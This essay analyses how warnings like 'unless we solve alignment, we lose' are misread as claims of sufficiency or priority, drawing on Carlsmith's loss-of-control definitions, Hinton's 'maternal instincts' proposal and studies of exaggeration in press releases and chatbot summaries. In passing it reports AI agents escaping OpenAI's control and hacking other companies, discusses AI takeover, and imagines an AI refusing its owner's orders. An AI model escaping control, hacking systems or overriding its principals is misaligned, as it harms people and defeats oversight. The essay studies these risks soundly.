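The people who warn most forcefully that misaligned AI will kill us ask first for governments to stop the technology, not for more alignment research. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares want an international authority to monitor every cluster of more than eight of 2024's top chips, and they want it to be illegal to keep publishing research that makes AI more powerful. Bensinger and colleagues, who include both men, list a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" as the way to avert catastrophe.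 A listener who inferred from their warning that they consider alignment research the top priority would therefore be wrong.

### "The only good outcome"

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton argued that attempts to keep AI submissive would fail once it was much smarter than people, and that developers should give it "maternal instincts" so that it cares about people. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said, according to Egan's CNN report, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*.

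This sentence has the same form as the alignment warning and makes caring AI a necessary condition. But Hinton also called caring AI "the only good outcome", which means that caring AI is good and that nothing else is. He therefore came close to saying that caring AI is sufficient, so listeners didn't have to infer it.

CNN's headline is faithful to that, except for "reveals the only way", which suggests that Hinton has a method. He told the audience that he didn't know how to do it technically. Rogelberg (2025) reported the same speech for *Fortune* in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*, and described maternal behaviour as AI's "best bet" for not threatening humanity. That is weaker than calling it necessary, because something else might work. Another *Fortune* article presents the proposal as an answer to "the risk AI itself poses",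 which leaves open what to do about people who misuse AI.

Both of the critics Egan quotes correctly understood Hinton to be claiming that only one approach would work, and they disagreed. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called his idea "the wrong way to frame it" and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, preferred building collaborative relationships between people and AI.

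Hinton's phrase "the only good outcome" doesn't show that he thinks caring AI is unlikely. Egan reports that Hinton has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. If superintelligence is certain to arrive, "replace" means "wipe out", and caring AI is the only alternative, then his estimate implies at least an 80% chance that developers will produce caring AI. He probably didn't intend the estimate and the phrase to fit together so exactly.

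### "Only one part"

Writers can also emphasise something other than alignment. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation called STABL and set out its worldview in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They favour many defences against AI risks, "of which alignment is only one part". They write that resilience, by which they mean society's ability to withstand the harm that AI does, is "the most neglected component today" and "must become central".

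The first of these phrases rules out any suggestion that alignment is enough. In the others, Kapoor and colleagues openly claim that resilience is neglected and should take priority. They don't say that resilience is less likely to be achieved than alignment, or that alignment is unnecessary. A reader who took "only one part" to mean "an unimportant part" would make the same kind of mistake as someone who hears "necessary" as "sufficient".

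They also use the word "bottleneck", but to mean that human and organisational change, more than progress in AI's capabilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed this idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A bottleneck in this sense slows the spread of AI, but it isn't necessarily the condition on which survival most depends.

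Within a fortnight, the business adviser Mark Neely summarised Kapoor and colleagues' announcement in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026). He describes their position on institutions well and repeats their example of clinical trials, but mentions neither alignment nor resilience. He concludes that the speed of institutional change will set the pace of AI adoption, whereas Kapoor and colleagues had written "more than progress in capabilities", which leaves capabilities some influence. Neely emphasises institutional change because, he says, it is the part that leaders control. That is sensible for an audience of executives, but somebody who read only Neely wouldn't learn that the announcement had anything to do with defending society against AI.

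### Do people simply mean different things by "alignment"?

Some of these disagreements may come from different definitions of alignment rather than from listeners inferring more than was said. Solving alignment is by definition enough for a good outcome from AI if it means making AI serve humanity well, but not enough if it means making AI do what its developers or users intend, because they may intend harm.

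People use "alignment" in both ways. The philosopher Jonathan Rowson uses it broadly in *AGI: The tragic irony and the wrong priority* (2026), where he writes that AI is safe only "to the extent that" developers can align it with human interests and values. By that measure, perfect alignment would bring perfect safety. The podcast Clearer Thinking uses the word more narrowly when it asks who should steer a superintelligence "even if alignment were solved". That question would be odd if solving alignment already meant that AI served everyone well.

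People can mean very different things by "alignment". The motherly AI Hinton proposes might refuse its owner's orders for the owner's own good, so it would serve people well without being obedient. Aschenbrenner's ideal AI would obey its owner even if told to make paperclips all day.

Carlsmith gives a more careful definition than either. Carlsmith starts from the disaster he wants to prevent, a "loss of control", in which AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended and end up as the dominant actors on the planet, with people sidelined or dead. In his terms, people have solved alignment when they have done all of the following:

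- avoided a loss of control
- gained access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI
- built superintelligent AI agents, meaning systems that act on their own to pursue goals
- become able to use those agents' main beneficial abilities safely.

On this definition, "unless we solve alignment, we lose" is false if losing means losing control. Carlsmith points out that people could *avoid* the problem by never building superintelligent agents, perhaps getting the benefits from narrower AI instead. They could also *handle* it by building such agents and using them safely, but only for a few tasks, such as mathematical research. In both cases they would keep control without having solved alignment.

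Carlsmith counts only a loss of control as failure, so "If we fail at alignment, we lose control" is true by definition. Although "failing to solve" a problem and "not solving" it mean almost the same thing in ordinary speech, they are very different in his terms. A speaker who changes the sentence to "If we don't solve alignment, we lose control" is therefore making a claim that Carlsmith rejects.

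Carlsmith concedes that solving alignment may not be enough, mostly because of other people's actions. By the time one developer has solved it, a rogue AI may already be loose elsewhere. The developer may have too little power to restrain more reckless rivals, or its methods may be too slow or expensive for it to keep up with them. "Access" to the benefits means only that some people could use AI well. A totalitarian regime could have that access and use the AI mainly for oppression.

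The table compares four things that someone could mean. The third is a stricter standard that Carlsmith describes but doesn't adopt.

| What "solving alignment" means | Necessary for a good outcome from AI? | Sufficient for one? |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what its developers or users intend | Disputed, because safety measures might control an unaligned AI | No, because they may intend harm |
| All of Carlsmith's conditions hold | No, because people could avoid or handle the problem | No, because rivals may lose control or owners may misuse AI |
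| People are permanently secure against loss of control | Yes, apart from luck | No, because people could still misuse AI |
| AI serves humanity well | Yes, by definition | Yes, by definition |

Critics of alignment can also define a term so that it guarantees sufficiency. *Is AI Alignment Enough?* contrasts AI alignment with "human alignment", which its author calls both necessary and sufficient for safety. Human alignment means that humanity won't build a dangerously powerful AI until someone can prove it safe. If a friendly superintelligence destroyed every rival's chips, the author would count that as achieving human alignment by force. The term covers almost anything that prevents disaster, so the claim that human alignment is sufficient is nearly true by definition. The essay is still right that aligning one AI system today wouldn't stop other laboratories from building an unaligned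 one tomorrow.

Ambiguity can also make alignment look like the main bottleneck. In the invented example from the opening section, alignment had a 50% chance, preventing misuse 80% and coordination 40%, which gave a 16% chance of success. A speaker who uses "alignment" for all three together would say alignment has a 16% chance. A listener who thinks she means only obedience, and multiplies by the other two chances again, will put overall success at about 5%. He will also think obedience is far less likely than coordination, when the speaker thinks it is more likely.

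But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. Neither the 2023 statement nor Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis uses the word "alignment", yet people can still read too much into both. Aschenbrenner defines the word narrowly and still argues for prioritizing alignment. In the experiments with animal-sound buttons, listeners interpreted "if" as "if and only if" even though the meaning of "press the blue button" was clear.

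A survey could separate the two explanations. Researchers would ask people what they think would happen if someone solved alignment. Beforehand, they would tell half of them that an aligned AI does whatever its owner intends, good or bad, and they would give some of them the warning as an answer to "What could make us lose?" If ambiguity is the main cause, far fewer of the people who were given the definition should say that everything would turn out well. If the inference from "unless" is the main cause, the definition should change people's answers less than hearing the warning as an answer to that question does.

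Speakers can also reduce the confusion by saying which part of the problem they are discussing. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, told an audience in Texas that the non-technical aspects of the problem were "also crucially important" before setting them aside. His audience then had little reason to think he considered treaties unimportant just because he didn't discuss them.

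### How necessity can lead to priority

Someone can also argue properly from "alignment is necessary" to "alignment deserves the next unit of effort". The argument needs several more premises, which the people quoted above hold in different combinations:

1. Alignment is necessary for a good outcome from AI.
2. People are less likely to achieve it than any other necessary condition.
3. Nobody could undo a failure.
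4. Aligned AI would help people to meet the other conditions.
5. Few people work on alignment.
6. More work would make success noticeably more likely.

The claims about low odds and about help with other conditions are reasons to think alignment is the main bottleneck. The claims about neglect and progress concern how much each unit of effort would achieve. Irreversibility is a reason to work on alignment early, because nobody would get a second try.

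Aschenbrenner's case for pessimism is that developers align today's systems by having people judge their outputs, and people won't be able to judge the outputs of systems much smarter than themselves. If an AI proposed 100,000 lines of code for its own successor and said the successor would be safe, nobody could check. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub, shares some of this worry. He considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*).

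The best objection is that some specialists became much more hopeful after looking at the same evidence. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety because he thought existing methods would be enough to keep AI under control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

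If the chance of solving alignment in the invented example were 93%, raising it by five percentage points would add 1.6 points to the chance of success. Raising the chance of coordination by five points would add 3.7 points. Even if improving coordination still took twice the effort, it would now add more to the chance of success per unit of effort.

Both men had changed their minds before the summer of 2026. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that AI agents that had escaped OpenAI's control hacked other companies that summer. Those incidents are evidence that developers can't yet rely on agents to act as intended, but we can't tell from them whether alignment is harder than coordination, which also has a poor record.

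Which condition seems least likely to be met also depends on how people divide up the conditions. If alignment has a 50% chance, splitting it into two independent steps could give each a chance of about 71%, so both would look easier than alignment as a whole. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* lists misuse, misinformation and social upheaval as ways for AI to go wrong, besides AI causing harm on its own. Grouping the avoidance of the first three into one condition makes it look harder to meet than each would separately. A fair comparison has to be between projects that somebody could fund.

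Carlsmith warns that people could lose control of civilisation "permanently, involuntarily, maybe violently". A government can usually negotiate another treaty if it botches one, and it can change its policies if unemployment is high. But if superintelligent AI takes over, there may be nobody left who can correct the mistake.

However, other failures could be just as permanent. An engineered pandemic could kill everyone without any AI disobeying an order, and a dictator with a loyal superintelligent army might be impossible to remove. A botched treaty could also do permanent harm if the reckless race that follows ends in disaster. So irreversibility is a strong reason to put alignment ahead of problems people can fix later, but not ahead of these other catastrophes.

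**Help with everything else.** If aligned AI would help with the other problems, alignment could be the main bottleneck even when coordination is less likely, as in the opening section's arithmetic. The help Carlsmith has in mind includes designing safe successors, improving governance and dealing with reckless developers. Anyone who expects this help has a reason to work on alignment first and leave the other problems until it arrives.

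But the help might arrive too late. Governments may have to coordinate before anyone has an aligned superintelligence, because a race between developers could leave too little time to align anything. An aligned AI also helps whoever controls it, who may not want a treaty. Its obedience could even make misuse easier. Suppose that solving alignment lowers the chance of preventing misuse from 80% to 70%. In the invented example, with coordination still independent at 40%, raising the chance of solving alignment by ten points would then add 2.8 points to the chance of success instead of 3.2. That weakens the case for alignment but doesn't reverse it. The timing objection seems more serious, because help that comes after the decisive moment is useless.

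One more researcher usually adds more to a neglected field, because the first people in a field tend to take the most promising problems. If each doubling of a field produces the same amount of progress, as is commonly assumed, one more researcher contributes ten times as much in a field of 300 as in a field of 3,000.

Aschenbrenner's count of 300 alignment researchers dates from 2023, and the reviewer in Asterisk describes AI safety today as a thriving field. Aschenbrenner also compared alignment researchers only with people making AI more capable. This shows that alignment gets little attention compared with building AI, but not that it should come before coordination or resilience. To show that, he would have to count the people working on coordination and resilience.

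People who favour other work make similar comparisons. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* grants that alignment research has had the right focus, then calls the readiness of institutions the "neglected other" side of the problem. Its evidence is that institutions get a tiny fraction of what companies spend on making AI more capable. Alignment, institutions and resilience could all be neglected compared with capability research, and nobody quoted here gives figures that would show which is the most neglected.

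**Room for progress.** Aschenbrenner thinks that slow progress so far is almost no evidence against alignment being solvable, because so little good work has gone into it. He compares the situation with February 2020, when a well-funded effort could have led to a covid vaccine within months but nobody had started one. People who are more worried than he is object that if alignment is too hard to solve before somebody builds superintelligence, money for alignment research achieves little, and the effort should go into preventing anyone from building it.

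Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Aschenbrenner that today's methods won't work on superintelligence, and they would agree that far too few people had tried to find better ones. But they want governments to halt AI development first. Someone who hears Aschenbrenner say that alignment is necessary and concludes that he wants more alignment researchers has understood him, but the same conclusion about Yudkowsky and Soares would miss their main request, even though they rate the danger of misaligned AI far higher than he does.

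## How qualifiers are lost or kept in press releases, headlines and summaries

Most people learn what a researcher thinks about AI from a headline, a news story or a chatbot's summary. Each retelling can drop a qualifier, a phrase that limits a claim, such as "necessary but not sufficient". Most research on these losses concerns health news, where researchers can compare a news story with its press release and the original journal article.

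### From the journal article to the news

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, and 668 news stories about the same research, with the original journal articles. A claim counted as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article. For example, if an article reported only that people who drank more wine had more cancer, "drinking wine increases cancer risk" was an exaggeration.

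| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, when the press release had it | News stories with it, when the press release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim from correlational research | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Stronger claim about humans from research on animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration that newspapers get blamed for was already in the universities' press releases, which scientists usually approve. The figures don't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because a press officer and a journalist could each have drawn the same tempting conclusion from the journal article. But journalists rely heavily on press releases, so that probably isn't the whole explanation.

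The evidence is strongest for causal claims. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated an earlier study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. Exaggeration in press releases was again linked to exaggeration in the news for causal claims, but not for advice. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) suggests that exaggerated advice is hard to define, since a writer may have good reason to phrase advice differently for doctors and for the public.

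Some qualifiers are missing from the journal article itself. In the 2020 study, about 40% of 168 peer-reviewed articles based on correlational evidence made causal claims. Comparing press releases or news stories with the article won't reveal this loss. Likewise, if an AI researcher leaves "but not sufficient" out of her own paper, people who later write about the paper can't be blamed for dropping it.

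### Do caveats cost coverage?

Press officers may leave out caveats for fear that journalists will ignore a cautious story. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) tested whether they do, using 534 press releases from leading journals, including *The Lancet* and *Nature*, and 462 from universities. A typical caveat was that people with high levels of vitamin D might be healthier in general, so vitamin D might not be what protects them from bowel cancer.

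Only 15% of press releases that gave explicit advice had a caveat about it, and 14% of those on correlational research had one about cause and effect. Of the press releases that gave advice, 48% of those with a caveat got news coverage, compared with 56% of those without. Of those that made causal claims, 63% with a caveat got coverage, compared with 47% without.

The evidence on advice is weak because only 29 of the press releases that gave advice had caveats. The true effect could be anything from a loss of 28 percentage points to a gain of 12. For causal claims, press releases with caveats did better, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but press officers may have added caveats mainly to stories they expected to do well anyway. Caveats about cause and effect therefore probably don't reduce news coverage much, but these results don't show that they attract journalists.

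When a press release included a caveat, 46% or 47% of the resulting news stories included one too, and the rest dropped it. When the press release had no caveat, about 10% of stories included one. Sumner and colleagues warn that journalists might ignore caveats more often if caveats became common.

Caveats were as common in exaggerated press releases as in others, so a caveat doesn't guarantee that the rest of the release is careful. A headline could overstate the finding even when a later paragraph corrected it.

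### A randomised trial

To find out whether changing press releases changes the news, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a trial with nine British press offices. The offices sent in press releases before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned 312 of them to four groups:

- **Control (89):** They suggested an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage".
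- **Matched claims (64):** They suggested making the headline and main claims fit the evidence, with words such as "may" or "linked to" for correlations and direct causal language for experiments.
- **Added statement (79):** They suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect.
- **Both changes (80).**

The press offices could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. They adopted 35 of 59 suggested changes to main claims, 66 of 111 suggested statements, and only 9 of 22 suggested changes to headlines.

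Many press releases also had careful wording before the researchers suggested anything. Among those about observational studies, 91% of main claims ended up cautious in the groups that got suggestions about claims, and 82% did in the groups that got none. The trial therefore compared groups of press releases that were already much alike.

For this reason, Adams and colleagues analysed their 2,257 news stories in two ways. They first compared the groups as randomised, whether or not the press office had followed the suggestion. They then compared press releases by the wording journalists saw. In each cell below, the first figure is for press releases with the suggestion or wording, and the second is for those without.

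| Outcome | As randomised | By final wording |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines that fitted the evidence | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
| Main claims in the news that fitted the evidence | 62% and 60% | 67% and 39% |
| News stories with a statement about cause and effect | 15% and 10% | 20% and under 1% |
| Press releases with matched claims that got coverage | 55% and 55% | 58–60% for both |
| Press releases with an added statement that got coverage | 53% and 56% | 66% and 52% |

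Only the randomised comparison is enough on its own to show that the suggestions had an effect, and the only reliable improvement it found in the news was four percentage points in headlines. The differences were much larger when press releases were compared by their final wording, but press offices that chose careful wording may have differed in other ways. Neither comparison found a reliable loss of coverage.

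Even when a press release stated whether the study could show cause and effect, four out of five news stories left the statement out. Adams and colleagues think more stories would have kept it if it had been a quotation from a scientist. Most of the statements were in the press office's own text because getting scientists to approve new quotations took too long.

If this carries over to AI, a separate sentence saying that alignment isn't enough will often disappear before the news reaches readers. Headlines may be a particular problem, because press offices rejected most suggested changes to them.

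Press offices can change their habits outside a trial. Bratton and colleagues compared press releases from the first half of 2014 with those from the first half of 2015, just after Sumner and colleagues published their widely discussed first study. The share that presented a correlation as a cause fell from 28% to 13%. Sumner's study may have helped, but the rate in 2011 was about 19%, so the 2014 rate may just have been unusually high.

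Over the same period, the share of news stories with such claims went from 30% to 20%, a change small enough to be chance. Bratton and colleagues show why a modest fall is what one should expect. Suppose that 70% of news stories exaggerate when the press release does, and 15% when it doesn't. The expected rates of exaggeration in the news are then:

- 2014: 0.70 × 28% + 0.15 × 72% = 30%
- 2015: 0.70 × 13% + 0.15 × 87% = 22%

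Halving the exaggeration in press releases would remove only about a quarter of the exaggeration in the news, because journalists also add their own.

### What readers do with a caveat

A caveat may have no effect even when readers see it. In experiments on corrections, people who read that gas cylinders in a closet caused a fire kept mentioning the cylinders after learning that the closet was empty. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) examines whether readers ignore caveats in the same way, and whether caveats make a story less interesting.

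In the first experiment, 164 people read nine short news stories, including one about testosterone reducing empathy. Some versions ended with the scientists calling for more research before generalising. Others added a specific reason, which in the testosterone story was that the task was simple and had tested only part of empathy. Participants rated either how confident the researchers were or how interesting the story was.

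In the first three experiments, readers judged the researchers to be more cautious when a story had a caveat, but found the story no less interesting or easy to understand. In a fourth, journalism students in a mock newsroom chose which press releases to publish. Neither caveats nor qualifying words in headlines affected their choices.

This is encouraging, but a reader can notice a researcher's caution without drawing the right conclusion about the subject. Someone who reads that "alignment alone won't be enough" might think the researcher sounds careful and still assume that alignment is most of what people need. These participants were also paid to read short texts to the end. In *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations*, press officers told interviewers that a caveat should be present but didn't much mind where it went. Journalists have often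 noted that few people finish an article, so a caveat in the last paragraph may satisfy the press office but reach very few readers.

Ordinary people may also tolerate caution less than editors do when deciding what to share. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, used a language model to rate the uncertainty of over two million Twitter posts about research. People shared the more uncertain posts less often. A controlled experiment with posts written to sound more or less certain gave the same pattern, which suggests that the difference wasn't only due to confident posts describing more exciting findings.

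So a qualified claim may get into the newspaper as easily as an unqualified one but then spread less widely. How much uncertainty readers see also depends on the outlet. Fiscutean and Rosu measured the language of uncertainty in coverage of the Covid-19 pandemic and found that it increased early on in both general and science-focused media. By the declared end of the pandemic, it had returned to its earlier level in general media but remained high in science-focused outlets.

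### Summaries written by language models

People increasingly ask a chatbot to summarise research for them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models on 4,900 summaries, mostly of abstracts from leading science and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of the following:

- described a result as true of a whole category, without saying how many or which people it applied to
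- used the present tense, as in "coffee does not" instead of "coffee did not"
- recommended an action.

One abstract concluded that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries did. Where the researchers tried three different prompts, it gives the range.

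| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76–93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65–80 |
| DeepSeek | 46–87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24–39 |

The Claude models' summaries didn't reliably differ from the original abstracts in how often they drew broad conclusions. Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely for most of the others, and roughly doubled the odds across all the models. Using the models' least random setting cut those odds by about three-quarters.

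These rates measure how broad the wording is, not how often it is false. Some broad conclusions are justified, and many readers wouldn't mind a change of tense. Peters and Chin-Yee treat any broadening as a fault because the user asked only for a summary.

Retellings of this study dropped some of its qualifiers. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that the models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure was the highest for any model and came from Llama when the prompt asked for accuracy. It counted broader conclusions, not inaccurate ones. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* states that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely to oversimplify than human experts. The comparison with experts used only 600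 of those summaries, and none of the 600 came from Llama.

The phrase "five times more likely" goes back to the paper's abstract, which describes an odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times". If 30% of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, that ratio would mean that 68% of the models' summaries did, just over twice the experts' share.

Newer research has found a related problem with uncertainty. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models from 2025 summarise medical notes for doctors or rewrite them for patients. When a model mentioned a diagnosis from the notes, it kept the original degree of certainty less than half the time. In about two cases out of five, it dropped the qualifying words and stated the diagnosis as definite, so that "possible pneumonia" became "pneumonia". (About a third of the statements in the notes were denials, such as "no evidence of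 pneumonia", so the figure isn't only about hedges.)

Instructing the models to keep uncertain statements uncertain did help here, raising the best result to 63% for summaries but only to 48% for the versions written for patients. Naming the kind of qualifier to keep may work better than asking for accuracy in general, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. Misunderstanding wasn't the main reason the models failed, since one of them was right 78% of the time when Du and colleagues asked it directly how certain a statement was.

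Two other papers suggest where the extra confidence might come from. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated scientific conclusions, including unqualified general statements, higher than laypeople or scientists did. A model that finds such statements more credible than people do might use them too freely. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a model judged the main result to be stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion section. That test used one model and one publisher, but many AI tools can read only the abstract of a paywalled article.

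Nobody seems to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's test on the leading models of late 2026, and the original results don't show a steady enough trend to predict how those models would do. ChatGPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than both.

### Losing "but not sufficient"

These studies examine how correlations get reported as causes, narrow findings as broad ones, and possibilities as facts. None of them tracks what happens to "necessary but not sufficient". *Causal theory error in college students' understanding of science studies* comes closest, noting that media reports often highlight a single cause and ignore alternatives that the journal article named. But those alternatives are competing explanations, whereas a good outcome may need both alignment and the prevention of misuse.

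"But not sufficient" may also be easier to cut unnoticed than a hedge such as "may". Cutting "may" from "wine may increase cancer risk" produces a claim that goes beyond the evidence, so a fact-checker can object. If an editor shortens "alignment is necessary but not sufficient" to "alignment is necessary", the researcher still agrees with the sentence, but it no longer stops readers from inferring that alignment would be enough.

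Software has the same trouble detecting such cuts. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, point out that an omission leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. Their method changes one fact in the source and measures whether a language model assigns the same summary a lower probability. If the summary left that fact out, the change should make little difference. After they adjusted for harmless rewording, the method scored about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, propose that AI tools for reading research report how much they removed and whether the reader can recover it.

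Unlike the qualifiers in these studies, "necessary but not sufficient" doesn't express doubt. A researcher can be certain both that alignment is necessary and that it isn't enough, so the phrase may not discourage people from sharing a post the way "might" and "could" seem to.

The 2014 study of press releases contains a qualifier of this kind. In both the introduction and the discussion, Sumner and colleagues explain that accurate claims are not sufficient for the public to make well-informed choices about health, and call them "a necessary starting point". The abstract omits this point and describes more accurate press releases as "a key opportunity" for reducing misleading news. This narrower claim doesn't contradict the rest of the paper, but someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that better press releases are the main thing the public needs.

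## Wordings that prevent the inference, and what they cost

A speaker can choose words that leave listeners less to infer, though she can't stop an editor or a chatbot from trimming them. The table lists six rewordings of "unless we solve alignment, we lose" and the likely effect of each on three readings that go beyond the original words. Most of the entries are extrapolated from experiments on other subjects.

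| Rewriting | "Solving alignment is enough" | "It's the main bottleneck" | "It's the top priority" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative form: "Nothing goes well unless we solve alignment." | Less likely | No effect | No effect |
| Question stated: "You asked what happens if alignment fails. We lose." | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| Other conditions named: "If alignment, the prevention of misuse or international coordination fails, we lose." | Ruled out | Less likely | Less likely |
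| Specialist's disclaimer: "I work on alignment and can't speak for the rest. Unless we solve it, we lose." | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| Qualifier: "Solving alignment is necessary but not sufficient." | Ruled out | No effect, or more likely | No effect |
| Open priority claim: "The next million dollars would do more good in alignment than in coordination." | Little effect | Little effect | Stated openly |

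### What each rewriting does

The smallest change is to put the warning in the negative. In the marble experiment, people leaned towards an "if and only if" reading of "unless" after "every" but not after "no", so a negative warning may lead fewer listeners to conclude that solving alignment is enough. The evidence is weak, since "few", another negative word, didn't have the same effect. The negative warning also still mentions only alignment, so listeners have as much reason as before to think it is the bottleneck.

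When a speaker states the question, listeners know what the answer is meant to cover. If somebody has asked only what happens when alignment fails, listeners can't infer anything from the speaker's silence about misuse. A change of question like this made "only if" responses much rarer in the button experiments, though Cariani and Rips mostly found no effect.

Evcen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Farr in which selling either an eel or a pike would earn 2.50 euros. Participants always saw the answer "If you sell an eel, you get 2.50 euros." More of them judged this sufficient when the question was "What happens if I sell an eel?" than when it was "When do I get 2.50 euros?" Cariani and Rips object that people may only have noticed that the answer left out the pike. Even so, if a speaker answers "What could make us lose?" by mentioning only alignment, listeners who know about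 misuse may think she is dodging the question.

Farr concludes that people seldom hear "if" as "only if" unless the if-clause is in focus, which roughly means that it supplies the new information. English speakers often mark focus with stress, so "if alignment fails, we *lose*" may be safer than "if *alignment* fails, we lose". A question the speaker asks herself protects less against the bottleneck reading, because listeners can wonder why she chose that question.

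If a writer names the other conditions, readers don't have to infer whether there are any. If failing at coordination is also enough to lose, then solving alignment can't be enough to win, unless it guarantees coordination. People seem to follow such sentences easily. As an attention check, Evcen and colleagues sometimes had Mary say, "If you press any of the buttons, it will play a dog barking." Participants then answered correctly about another button more than 98% of the time, although the researchers had excluded a few people who failed these checks.

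A list also makes listeners less likely to think the speaker singled out alignment, though they may take the order for a ranking. They may also assume that the list is complete and that meeting all three conditions guarantees success. Saying "We need at least these three things" would help prevent this. A bare list doesn't suit speakers like Carlsmith, who expects aligned AI to help with the other problems, because it makes the problems look unconnected.

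A specialist who adds "I work on alignment" explains why she named that condition, so a listener has less reason to think she chose it because it is the hardest. Kirfel and colleagues haven't tested whether listeners reason this way.

She can say "I can't speak for the rest" to warn listeners not to infer anything from her silence about misuse. In the button experiments, people seldom drew such inferences when Mary had skipped a button, but they had watched her skip it. A verbal hint can also work, at least with "some". Evcen and colleagues describe an experiment by Bergen and Grodner (2012) in which people read that someone had either "meticulously compiled" or "skimmed" an investment report, and then that some of the investments had lost money. They read the next words, "the rest", faster after "meticulously compiled", which suggests that they had already taken "some" to mean "not all".

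The disclaimer has to be true. If a researcher went into alignment because she had compared the dangers and thought misalignment was the hardest to deal with, she would hide a relevant opinion by saying she focuses on it merely because it is her job.

Calling alignment "necessary but not sufficient" rules out the idea that alignment is enough, no matter why the listener thinks the speaker mentioned it. But the listener can still infer that alignment is the main bottleneck. Suppose alignment has a 20% chance of success and two other conditions each have a 90% chance. Solving alignment then isn't sufficient, but alignment is still by far the main bottleneck.

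Saying that a condition isn't sufficient might even make listeners more confident that it is the main bottleneck. In Kirfel and colleagues' study, participants inferred that a named cause was the unlikely one when the outcome needed both causes, but not when either cause was enough. Someone who hears that alignment isn't sufficient learns that success takes several things, and may conclude that the speaker has named the scarcest, though nobody seems to have tested this.

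If a speaker states her priority claim openly, listeners don't have to guess where she wants the effort to go. She also has to say what she is comparing alignment with, so a critic can ask for her estimates. No experiment here shows whether this stops people from inferring anything further. A speaker with no view on priorities can say, "I'm not claiming that alignment should come first."

To prevent all three readings, a speaker has to combine several of these wordings. She could say, "I work on alignment. If it fails, we lose, but misuse could ruin us even if it succeeds, and I don't know which danger is harder to prevent or needs more money." That takes 32 words instead of six, and a reporter may well quote only "if it fails, we lose". In the press-release trial, most news stories left out the separate statement about cause and effect.

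It may be safer to put the limit inside the main clause, as in "failing at alignment is one of several mistakes that would each finish us". An editor can't remove "one of several" without rewriting the quotation. The trial didn't test whether such a limit survives more often, so this is a guess.

### Carbon removal: necessary, but not a substitute

Climate researchers have a similar problem. Countries can't eliminate every source of greenhouse gases, so reaching net zero will require taking some carbon dioxide back out of the air. Critics fear that people who hear that this removal is necessary will treat it as a substitute for cutting emissions.

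The usual remedy is to say that we need to do both, meaning cut emissions and remove carbon from the air. Markusson, von Rothkirch and Dooley (2026), in *Beyond ‘doing both’*, call this empty and arrange the wordings people use from vague to precise. One company, near the vague end, compares the problem to a bath and says we must turn off the tap and also unplug the drain. An insurer is more precise, saying that emissions cuts come "first and foremost". The most precise examples give quantities. The Club of Rome stated that by 2050 the world must end its use of coal without carbon capture, and cut its use of oil and gas without capture by 60–90%.

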